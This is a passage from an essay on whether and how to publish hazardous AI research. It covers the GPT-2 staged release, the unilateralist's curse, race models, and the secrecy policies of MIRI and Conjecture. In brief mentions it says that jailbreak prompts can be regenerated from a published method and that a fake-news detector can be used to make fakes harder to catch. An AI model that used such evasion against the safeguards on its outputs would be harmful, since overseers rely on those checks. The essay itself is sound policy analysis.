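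How much an attacker gains also depends on skill. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply a finding but unable to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A new scientific insight helps capable teams that had not quite reached it, code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and trained weights help those who could not afford the training. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, expected the zone to widen through "deskilling", as ready-made tools and manuals let less expert people use a method. The biology study described earlier suggests that language models can have the same effect, since novices used them to do what they mostly could not do with a search engine.

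Hagendorff also proposed rating a finding by how large and how near the possible harm is, how hard the knowledge is to get and use, and whether anyone would notice the misuse. He added questions about whether the harm is permanent and whether its source can be traced. These questions are useful because a single figure for H doesn't distinguish a fraud that a bank can refund from an epidemic.

Once defenders know about a problem, somebody still has to find a remedy and get it to the people at risk. A company can update its website for everyone at once, but replacing the locks in every apartment building takes years.

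### Why disclosure may protect less in AI than in computer security

Computer security has a long tradition of disclosing flaws, usually after privately warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe think this tradition is mostly justified. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find compared with scientific discoveries, so an attacker may well discover a given flaw without help.

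They contrast this with a 2003 case in which a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He came from computer security and followed that field's customs, but locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. The contrast is even stronger with nuclear weapons, since knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

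"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" compares much AI research to research on physical locks, whose flaws are harder to fix than those in software, because AI imitates people and so tends to exploit social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and which no one can patch. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but a telephone company would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and accept false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The researchers who built Grover, a system that generates fake news articles, found that when they discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

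Researchers cannot assume that defenders depend on their papers, because a company such as Facebook employs many AI experts and may reach the relevant insight first. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in "a significant fraction of cases". They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of science, so publication may still be right on balance in those cases.

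Their conclusion fits some AI flaws much better than others. A jailbreak against a model that runs on its developer's own computers resembles a flaw in a website because the developer can change a filter centrally, so warning the company before publishing should work about as well as it does for software. Kembery likewise lists patches for model bugs among the information that ought to spread. The resemblance is weaker if the fix blocks only the published prompts, since attackers could still use the paper's method to produce new ones.

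A flaw in an open-weight model is closer to the master-key problem, because the developer can't change the copies already in circulation. Publishing the flaw can still warn businesses that rely on the model, and may persuade the developer to train the next one differently.

The risk with capability insights is careless use rather than malicious use, and Shevlane and Dafoe extend their framework to careless users in an appendix. Here those users are engineers at rival companies, who are skilled enough to use almost anything they read. The only real fix is to solve the safety problem before they build a stronger system.

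Shevlane and Dafoe seem right about faked voices, open-weight models and capability insights, but too pessimistic about flaws that one company can fix on its own servers. They wrote before chatbots run that way became widespread. For most safety researchers deciding whether to publish, whether someone can release a fix is probably a better guide than whether the finding concerns AI.

### The staged release of GPT-2

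The dispute that prompted their paper began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. The company published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the full one for fear that people would use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", for example in fake news, product reviews and comments.

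OpenAI then released the model in stages, which it defended in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) as a way to gain time to study risks and benefits between releases. The small version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with about 1.5 billion, came out in November.

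According to CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers thought the delay in releasing GPT-2 was a bid for publicity that also made the work harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his team later published one in full, he said the danger was a reason for openness, because defenders needed the tools too. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

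When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it reported what it had learned. Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The full version scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one, and OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to go ahead. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that further training could make the model write propaganda for each of four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. It published the detector anyway, though it acknowledged that this would help adversaries evade it.

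The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

The delay may have prevented misuse, or the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The second explanation looks more likely, because others had replicated the model in whole or in part before November and no wave of abuse had followed. If so, OpenAI had set H too high for this model, but that is little evidence about stronger ones. OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as text generators grew more reliable. The reasoning from credibility scores also has a weakness that could matter more with a dangerous model. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, every step may look small even when the total change is large.

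The episode is some evidence about how long it takes others to reproduce a partly published result. Students did it in less than nine months, but they had OpenAI's paper to work from. Independent discovery could have taken much longer.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave a reason for releasing GPT-2 in stages that did not depend on the model being dangerous. He told MIT Technology Review that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them if none existed. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released Grover in stages, applauded the intention but questioned the publicity. The release worked moderately well as a rehearsal, since OpenAI kept to its schedule and published its reasoning. Stability AI's later attempt at a staged release was less successful. It offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service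 before releasing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### When several groups hold the same finding

Connor Leahy, an independent researcher who replicated GPT-2, announced on Twitter that he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI. After talking to the company and other researchers, he changed his mind and kept it private. His restraint made little difference, however, because the Brown students published their copy.

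This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for information to be released too often when any one of several well-meaning holders can release it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe it with a simple model. Suppose that publishing would do more harm than good, that *n* groups have the finding, and that each independently misjudges the matter and publishes with probability *p*. The chance that a given group holds back is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of release is

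*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If ten groups each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing a finding, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To reduce that to 5%, each group would have to cut its own chance of error to about 0.5%.

This can happen even if no group is selfish or reckless. Even if the groups' estimates are right on average, the most optimistic group decides whether the finding is published, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The effect is weaker if the groups tend to make the same mistakes. If they always reach the same verdict, ten groups pose no more risk than one. AI safety researchers read much of the same literature, so the figure in this example would probably be between 5% and 40%.

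One of the three kinds of remedy Bostrom and his co-authors suggest is for people who hold the same finding to pool their evidence and arguments, as Leahy and OpenAI did. But they may not know who else has the finding, and describing it to find out could spread the hazard.

A group can also adjust for the curse without consulting the others. It should ask how good publication would look if every other holder had considered it and declined, because only then does its own decision change the outcome. In one version of the model, the size of a typical error is 1 and initiatives are as likely to be good as bad. A lone decision-maker should then act whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but each of two decision-makers should require an estimate of 0.54, and each of four should require 1. These thresholds are hard to apply because few real decisions come with a numerical value and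 a known distribution of errors.

The remaining remedy is to keep one's opinion but leave the decision to the group. Holders can follow an existing law or custom, take a vote, or imagine how a vote would go and abide by that. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards acting, although nobody would accept it. Bostrom and his co-authors give a better example from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

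One objection to deference is that the majority is sometimes wrong. The paper gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong to do so, and if he had deferred to them, the public would not have seen the documents. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further, arguing that loyalty, fear of punishment and conformity already suppress dissent, and that a general rule of deference would slow progress further. On this view, cautious people should argue from the specific harm they foresee.

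Requiring a majority vote can block publication that would do good. If the case for publishing is subtle, each of ten groups might independently have only a 30% chance of seeing it. When any group may publish, the chance that at least one does is 97%. When six of the ten must agree, the chance of publication falls to about 5%. A rule that lets any member veto publication also creates the curse in reverse. If each of ten reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of harmless papers, and their errors are independent, the group will block about 40% of those papers.

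Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggest letting more people vote on such decisions, since many outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. They argue that even if unilateral action has done good overall, that may be because people used to defer far too much. They think the balance may have changed in science, which now gives prizes for being first.

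A commenter on the LessWrong essay made what may be the better argument against simple voting, which is that the curse assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. AI companies that hold evidence against their own products are in a similar position, so their votes to withhold it should count for less. People who favor publishing can also have mixed motives, since, as Kembery notes, a researcher's reputation may depend on whether a new technique is published.

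Some deference still seems right for hazardous technical details, mainly because a group can publish a withheld finding later but cannot take back a published one. That argument is much weaker for evidence of wrongdoing, where delay may help the wrongdoer.

### When rivals learn how close they are

Publishing a finding can also be risky even if readers cannot use it themselves. A company may hesitate to publish how capable its systems are, because rivals might rush out their own models in response. Shevlane and colleagues include this in their list of hazards.

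*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this danger mathematically. Two states compete to build a powerful technology, such as a new weapon or an advanced AI system. Each draws a random research capability *x*, then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *η* if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *η* is the enmity between the states.

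The better performer does not always win. State *i* beats state *j* with probability

*e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))*

where *k* is performance and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *m* is 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52% chance, hardly better than a coin toss. If *m* is 20, the same lead gives it 88%. Cutting corners on safety therefore gains a state little in a race that depends largely on luck, and a lot in a decisive one.

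The model compares three conditions. Under "no information", neither state knows even its own capability. Under "private information", each knows only its own, and under "public information", each knows both. The no-information condition is never more dangerous than the private one, because states that cannot tell whether they are ahead are reluctant to take risks. This result has little practical use, though, because a company can hardly avoid knowing what its own models can do.

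Making capabilities public reduces competition between states that learn they are far apart, since the laggard is unlikely to win. But states that learn they are close may cut safety sharply to gain a small edge. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. If *η* is 0.9, the chance of disaster is 50% with a lead of 0.45 and 90% with a lead of 0.09.

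When information is private, the danger comes mostly from weak states that take risks because they suspect they are behind. In a simulation with *η* at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, private information was more dangerous than public information until *m* reached about 6, and less dangerous above that. Other settings would move the crossing point. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities could increase the danger. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, that result depended on the assumption that the better performer is certain to win.

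Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4 such missiles and the Americans 40. Better information would probably have calmed that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were close behind in space and made them speed up. These cases make both effects plausible but do not test the model, because nobody measured *m* and other explanations are available. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

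In November 2026, OpenAI deliberately gave its rivals some of this information. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text after their initial training. Perplexity measures how badly a model guesses the next word or piece of a word, so lower is better, and OpenAI reports its logarithm. That figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be.

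The Hindustan Times pointed out in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* that AI companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets. Pachocki admitted that publication would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none would cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. One milestone he suggested was a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

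The race model gives some reason to worry about this. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging decisiveness by how quickly and surely the competitors expect research to advance, and Pachocki thinks AI could bring a rush of improvements in initial training as soon as 2027. If he is right, the race may be entering the phase in which knowing that rivals are close does most harm. But the model leaves out what he was trying to achieve. Its states cannot make agreements, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information could play a different role if they could, because each could make its own restraint depend on the other's. An agreed limit can work only if the parties can see who is approaching it. Disclosure also benefits the public if *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is right that racing encourages secrecy and so makes the risks harder to debate openly.

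OpenAI's disclosure was also one-sided, a condition the model does not cover: other companies learned something about OpenAI, which learned nothing about them. What they learned was limited because Pachocki published scores rather than methods, and he measured them on OpenAI's own code, which competitors presumably cannot use to score their models. This protects OpenAI but makes the scores a poor basis for a common limit. Microsoft's AI chief objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Pachocki conceded that developers would have to find a way to compare them.

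A limit on perplexity alone would also miss a great deal. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed the disclosure, noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from models that reason step by step, which the score does not reflect.

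OpenAI accepted a fairly certain but modest competitive disadvantage, and perhaps some added risk of a faster race, for a benefit that depends mostly on what other companies do. Publishing was reasonable if it makes an agreement noticeably more likely. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect, and in early coverage, reporters found no comparable figures from any other laboratory.

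## Secrecy rules inside research organisations

Deciding separately whether to share each finding takes time, and researchers may accidentally reveal one before they have decided. Some organisations have therefore adopted standing rules about what their staff may share. In 2018 MIRI began keeping most of its research private by default, and in 2022 Conjecture wrote a detailed procedure for keeping projects secret. Both were worried mainly about revealing insights that could advance AI capabilities.

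### MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" rule

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings, and called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about dangerous AI research.

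The rule accompanied a research programme that MIRI had begun the year before. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI thought systems built this way would be too opaque to align, and it wanted a different foundation that would be transparent from the start. It called its general aim "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave the example of infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but can now be learned from a book.

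Soares argued that it is very hard to tell in advance where such basic insights will lead. He suggested that an alignment theory might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer gives a lower and an upper bound for each result instead of a single number. This tells the user how large the error might be but makes nothing run faster, so an alignment theory of that sort would be safe to publish widely. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Researchers might need five or ten years to find out which kind of theory they had, so Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

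He accepted that this argument is weaker if existing methods are already close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence work on capabilities. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

MIRI's other main reason was psychological. Some of its researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose implications for capabilities they had not yet checked. People reported thinking more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the new rule, they could have an idea, discuss it with colleagues and assess its safety only when someone wanted to release it. The evidence for this benefit is reports from MIRI's own researchers, including Soares, and MIRI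 published no measurements. The benefit is still plausible, and a reader who knew biosecurity recognised the same avoidance of ideas in that field.

Some of MIRI's reasons for withholding research had nothing to do with hazards. Writing papers takes time, and MIRI doubted that outsiders would gain much from its half-finished thoughts. Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Much of what MIRI withheld may therefore have been unfinished rather than hazardous, so the amount it withheld is a poor guide to how much hazardous information it had.

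### What the rule was expected to cost

MIRI listed five drawbacks of keeping its research secret. It would have more trouble attracting and judging new researchers, because secrecy makes it harder to try out a collaboration and learn who works well together. Outside researchers would miss ideas that could have sped up their work, and MIRI would get less criticism and advice in return. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. Secrecy would also create social difficulties and paperwork.

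MIRI expected these drawbacks to be substantial. It planned to work hard on the recruiting problem, was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, and thought it would probably face the rest in full. It thought it could now bear them because money was less scarce and other groups were doing more of the outreach. On balance, it expected the rule to speed up its research considerably.

LessWrong readers discussed the announcement under *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018). One called the rule a very bad strategy for building a research field, though sensible for an organisation that wanted only to make progress itself. Another pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years learn the subject, and test whether they are suited to it, by reading what MIRI publishes. Someone planning a dissertation on related problems feared spending it on insights MIRI already had.

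A commenter made a case for separate work, citing NASA's practice of having three teams write the same software independently so that a mistake by one is unlikely to appear in all three. But NASA can compare the three programs. If one team never shows its work, the others cannot learn from its mistakes or correct them.

MIRI's review of 2018 gives figures on recruiting and fundraising, but they don't measure the rule's effect because most of that year came before the announcement. MIRI added three research staff in 2018. It had aimed to add ten by the end of 2019, but now thought six to eight more likely. It raised just over $5.1 million, 12% less than in 2017, and attributed the drop to an unusual wave of cryptocurrency gifts in December 2017. It found people mainly by meeting them. It held eight workshops for computer scientists and took on nine summer and autumn interns at higher pay than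 before, spending about $170,000 more than planned. An organisation with less money could not have replaced publications with workshops so easily as a way to recruit.

The review does show that secrecy had already made progress harder to judge. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's older line of theoretical research, had predicted how much progress its public work would show in each of five areas. The published results fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. But more of the research had stayed private than he expected, so MIRI said these results did not represent its overall progress. It then stopped making such predictions because it could not foresee what it would disclose.

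### What became of the research

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. He also thought the project had moved too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved to different experiments.

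Secrecy was not among the causes Soares listed, but it could have contributed to two of them. If the theory was flawed, outside critics might have found the flaw sooner, and if MIRI carried out the work badly, a wider choice of recruits and collaborators might have helped. Publishing would have made no difference if the problem was too hard. Soares could not say which explanation was right, and outsiders cannot examine the work, so the failure does not show that secrecy was harmful.

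MIRI kept most of its research secret and warned that the part it published was unrepresentative. It considered its most interesting public work of the year to be "Cartesian frames", a new way to describe an agent and its surroundings, and "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of reasoning for cases where none of the reasoner's hypotheses may be true. Outsiders cannot tell whether the secret work was better or worse. The benefits of secrecy are equally hard to see, because keeping a capability insight from a rival laboratory would have no visible result.

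MIRI's finances fared better than it had feared. Its spending roughly doubled, from $3.75 million in 2018 to a little over $7.4 million in 2020. But the share of its income that came from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, rose from about 27% in 2018 to about 69% of the roughly $6.4 million MIRI reported for 2020. This could be because secrecy deters small donors more than a foundation that can ask questions privately. MIRI also held no formal fundraiser that winter, however, which could explain much of the change.

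In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its top priorities, ahead of research. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the public and politicians were more willing to listen than it had expected. It now hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI again did not cite secrecy as a reason for the change, though the new strategy depends on openness, since MIRI wants to share its view of the danger with as many people as possible. One staff member recorded her dissent, arguing that technical research was still MIRI's greater strength over the longer term and could give regulators better evidence.

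The question of what MIRI had withheld came up again in comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. One reader thought that hiding most of one's work might be acceptable when asking a few large donors for money but was a poor way to ask the public. The reader suggested that MIRI could at least give each secret project's cost, the hours spent on it and whether it was still active. An employee, giving a personal view, replied that MIRI published no complete list of its outputs because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it "resulted in (essentially) nothing". The reader's request still seems reasonable, because a project's cost and hours would rarely reveal a hazardous idea.

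### Confidentiality in daily work

A smaller MIRI project shows how such rules can go wrong. Thomas Kwa was on a team that worked with Soares and finished in 2023. In the discussion of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, he explained that the team had said so little to other researchers because it believed Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that could help people build more capable AI as well as align it. The team thought this way of thinking might spread through conversation until it reached OpenAI. Kwa now thought the team had not had enough evidence for this and "should have shared more".

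Kwa also estimated the risk, though he called his numbers very rough. He gave a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful for capabilities. If it was, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful and a 50% chance if they talked to many people without publishing. The chance that it was both useful and spread was therefore about 2% with care and 7.5% without, so caution removed a little over 5 percentage points. During the project he would have put the first figure at 45%, and caution would then have removed about 16 points. The team's views on secrecy could change this much without any leak or near miss because those views depended largely on how good its members thought their ideas were.

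Kwa and Soares also disagreed about what the rule had been. Kwa first wrote that keeping Soares's ideas confidential had been a condition of working with him. Soares answered that he had made the agreement with only one member of the team and that the others were bound by that member's judgment, though he accepted that not everyone might have been told this. Kwa then softened his account, saying that Soares had demanded secrecy in only a couple of cases but that the team usually preferred to get his opinion. Another participant had heard that MIRI's norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people. This is hearsay, but a team that is unsure of the rule will probably share less than it allows.

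Secrecy between colleagues at MIRI began before the 2018 rule. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a former researcher who reports being at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 recalls being told not even to ask other staff what they were working on, in case someone had to admit to having a secret project. Staff were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

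Critics found it absurd for a small group of people with the same goal to hide their work from one another, since they were the colleagues most likely to improve it. The usual defence is the need-to-know rule, under which people receive sensitive information only if their task requires it. Armies and intelligence services apply it even to trusted staff, because every organisation has some leaks and the rule limits how much each one reveals. The rule makes most sense when an organisation can say which tasks require which information, but this is often impossible to know in early theoretical research.

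### Conjecture's secret, private and public projects

Conjecture, whose chief executive Connor Leahy had once decided to keep his copy of GPT-2 private, turned the need-to-know rule into a written procedure in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards AGI and explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company.

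The case for limiting secrets to a few people is that each additional person makes a leak more likely. If each of *n* people keeps a secret with probability *p*, and their lapses are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is *pⁿ*. For 30 people, that chance is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% at 95%, and 4% at 90%. A similar calculation underlies the unilateralist's curse, except that here a single careless remark can release the secret without anyone deciding to publish it.

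Every project at Conjecture is classed as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. Staff may discuss a private project with certain groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another alignment organisation, and anyone may hear about a public one. Conjecture applies these levels mostly to whole projects and collections of code because single ideas are hard to keep track of. Some harmless material becomes secret as a result, but staff have fewer secrets to remember.

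Each secret or private project has an access document listing the people or groups who know about it and any details they may share more widely. An "infohazard coordinator" has access to every project, settles doubtful cases and keeps an overview of what the company is working on. Leahy held this post, with three named successors in case he could not serve.

The policy gives five examples of presumptive hazards, all concerned with training neural networks faster. The obvious ones are code that does this, a new technique for it, and a new theory that leads to such a technique. The other two are that Conjecture has used a published speed-up technique, and that it is interested in using one. These two are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense, because a competitor could read about the technique anyway but might take Conjecture's interest as a sign that it works.

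Conjecture's staff sign nondisclosure agreements, and anyone, including a senior manager, who leaks on purpose loses their job. Honest mistakes are treated leniently so that people will report them quickly. When Conjecture shares a secret with another organisation, it relies mostly on reputation, because alignment is a small field and someone who leaks an agreed secret may never be trusted again. This can work only if others learn who leaked, and it does little to deter someone who is leaving the field.

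The company also hoped that such rules would make collaboration easier. Two groups can speak more freely if both know what they may repeat and to whom. Inside the company, a written rule should make it less awkward for a researcher to refuse to answer a friend. MIRI's experience with Kwa's team gives this some support, since unwritten rules had left people unsure what was allowed.

### An invented project under Conjecture's rules

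Suppose Lena, a researcher at Conjecture, is working on a public project about how language models store facts. She notices that part of the network hardly changes after the early stages of training and suspects that freezing it from then on would make training cheaper.

Under the policy, a researcher with a new idea should treat it as hazardous until someone has checked it. She keeps it out of the group chat and takes it to her project leader or the coordinator. They meet, probably briefly, to discuss what the idea covers, where it has been written down, who knows about it, who ought to know and what level of secrecy it needs. Anyone may ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. A new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities should be secret even if nobody asks.

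The three of them start a separate secret project and put their names in its access document. Lena moves her notes to a folder that only they can open. The original project still needs the program that measures how much each part of the network changes, so they record in the access document that Lena may share it. From now on they discuss the secret project in person where possible, because written messages leave copies.

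Lena needs an engineer, Tom, to run the experiment. She asks the project leader first, and then everyone on the list can object. If someone does, the coordinator decides. He can also veto a choice that the others all support. Tom joins, so four people now know. If each has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is about 81%, compared with 21% if all 30 staff had known.

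At a conference, Lena meets someone from another group who describes almost the same idea. She may listen and find out how far the other person has got, but she may not share her own results, even if she will never have another chance. The policy says that the delay its procedure causes is deliberate. She may warn the other researcher about spreading the idea, but only if she is sure this won't reveal her own work. Otherwise she should consult the project leader and the coordinator.

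The experiment fails, and Lena wants to publish the negative result so that nobody else wastes time on it. All four people must agree before the project can become private. To make it public, all four must agree again, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and three other well-known alignment researchers as the outsiders. If each of the four people who must all agree has an independent 5% chance of objecting for a bad reason, the project has a 19% chance of getting stuck before any outsider sees it.

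Readers of the policy noticed that this unanimity rule becomes stricter as more people join a project. Requiring a large majority instead would fix this. Another reader expected the coordinator to become a bottleneck. If he oversees many projects and answers slowly, teams will put off sharing their work with colleagues who could help, and a project may be delayed by months.

Secret work is also hard on the people who do it. Conjecture noted that many of its staff were young immigrants who socialised mostly by talking to colleagues about their projects, and that stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak. It therefore considered giving people at least one project they could discuss, or letting them tell a trusted friend about a secret project in outline for emotional support. It also said it should by default avoid hiring people who find secrets hard to keep. This policy narrows the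 choice of recruits and may lead staff to hide the strain that makes leaks more likely. People with government security clearances can have a similar reason to keep quiet about personal problems.

### How to recognise a hazardous idea

One critic of Conjecture's policy asked a more basic question about how to decide whether an idea is hazardous at all. The policy explains how to handle a secret once a project has one, but apart from the five examples, it leaves project leaders and the coordinator to judge what is hazardous.

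This criticism is mostly right. Lena's case was easy because she hoped to make training cheaper. A tool that shows which parts of a network are useful would be a harder case, because it might help researchers find hidden aims in a model and also help engineers remove waste. Conjecture advises staff to share an idea without special precautions if it helps alignment and has a low probability of advancing capabilities, and to consult someone if they have any doubt. This advice does not define "low" or explain how to compare a small chance of a large advance with a good chance of a minor one.

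A complete definition is probably impossible, for the reason Soares gave when he compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Conjecture deals with this by making doubtful projects secret at first, which is sensible because its staff can release an idea later. But its quarterly review covers only the policy and the accuracy of the access documents, so nobody has to ask whether each secret still deserves protection. Even a short written reason for each secret would help, stating who could use the idea, what it would add to published work and when the team should reconsider. The team would consider much the same questions when deciding whether to publish a finding, so it would have most of the answers ready when someone asked to release it.

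### Review at Anthropic and other laboratories

The large AI companies have said much less about their procedures. Anthropic has stated that it regards no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI progress, and it has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. MIRI, by contrast, kept a result private unless someone made a case for releasing it. Anthropic's approach is closer to the comparison of risks and benefits described earlier, and its result depends heavily on who makes the comparison.

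Anthropic does not appear to have published its review procedure. It, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also seem to have published nothing in 2025 or 2026 that sets out who conducts such reviews, what the reviewers count as hazardous and how often they have stopped a paper. OpenAI has explained individual decisions, such as the staged release of GPT-2 and the publication of its perplexity scores, but those explanations concern work it eventually published, not findings it decided to withhold.

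A company could be more open about how it reviews papers without revealing their findings. It could publish its criteria, say whether anyone without a commercial interest takes part, and report each year how many papers the reviewers approved, changed or blocked. Outsiders still could not check a particular decision without independent verification. But they could see whether the reviewers ever decided against the company's commercial interests, for example by holding back a result that would have brought it good publicity. Such evidence would matter more for a large AI company than for MIRI, which had no product to protect.

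### What trust can and cannot do

Conjecture wrote its policy mainly to prevent accidental leaks. It explicitly left stopping spies to later policies, and it withheld the section on information security from the published version. The published rules include only a few technical measures, chiefly restricted folders and view-only copies of documents. The table adds some others that ordinary software makes possible.

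| Conjecture's rule | What software can enforce | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Only listed people may know a secret | Limits on who can open the files | What those people say in conversation |
| Outsiders must not see a document's old drafts | View-only copies without the editing history | Remembering to send such a copy |
| Private information stays within named groups | Separate logins for shared files | The discretion of everyone in each group |
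| Deliberate leaks lead to dismissal | Records of who opened or copied a file | The coordinator's judgment of what the person intended |

MIRI's published rule covers who may release a result but not how MIRI would detect a leak, so it relies almost entirely on trust. That may be adequate for half-formed theories that few outsiders want, but trust alone would be a reckless way to protect the weights of a model that researchers had deliberately made dangerous, because a thief could copy them without speaking to anyone.

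The coordinator is the weakest point in Conjecture's design because he can see every secret project, so an attacker who gained control of his account might be able to read them all. He also decides whether a leak was deliberate. If he is the suspect, the next person in line decides instead, and the company may bring in outside reviewers. Under the policy, he must follow the same sharing rules as everyone else, but those rules would not stop an attacker who had his password.

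## Ways to publish part of a finding

A group that decides against full publication can still publish a result without the method, show the method to a few vetted people, or delay publication until the danger has passed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 paper by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, arranges these choices into four levels and adds a procedure for choosing among them. The scheme is still a proposal, but several organisations already do something similar to parts of it.

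### The four levels

| Level | What researchers release | What they still have to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data, the test procedure and combined results | The released files, against tampering |
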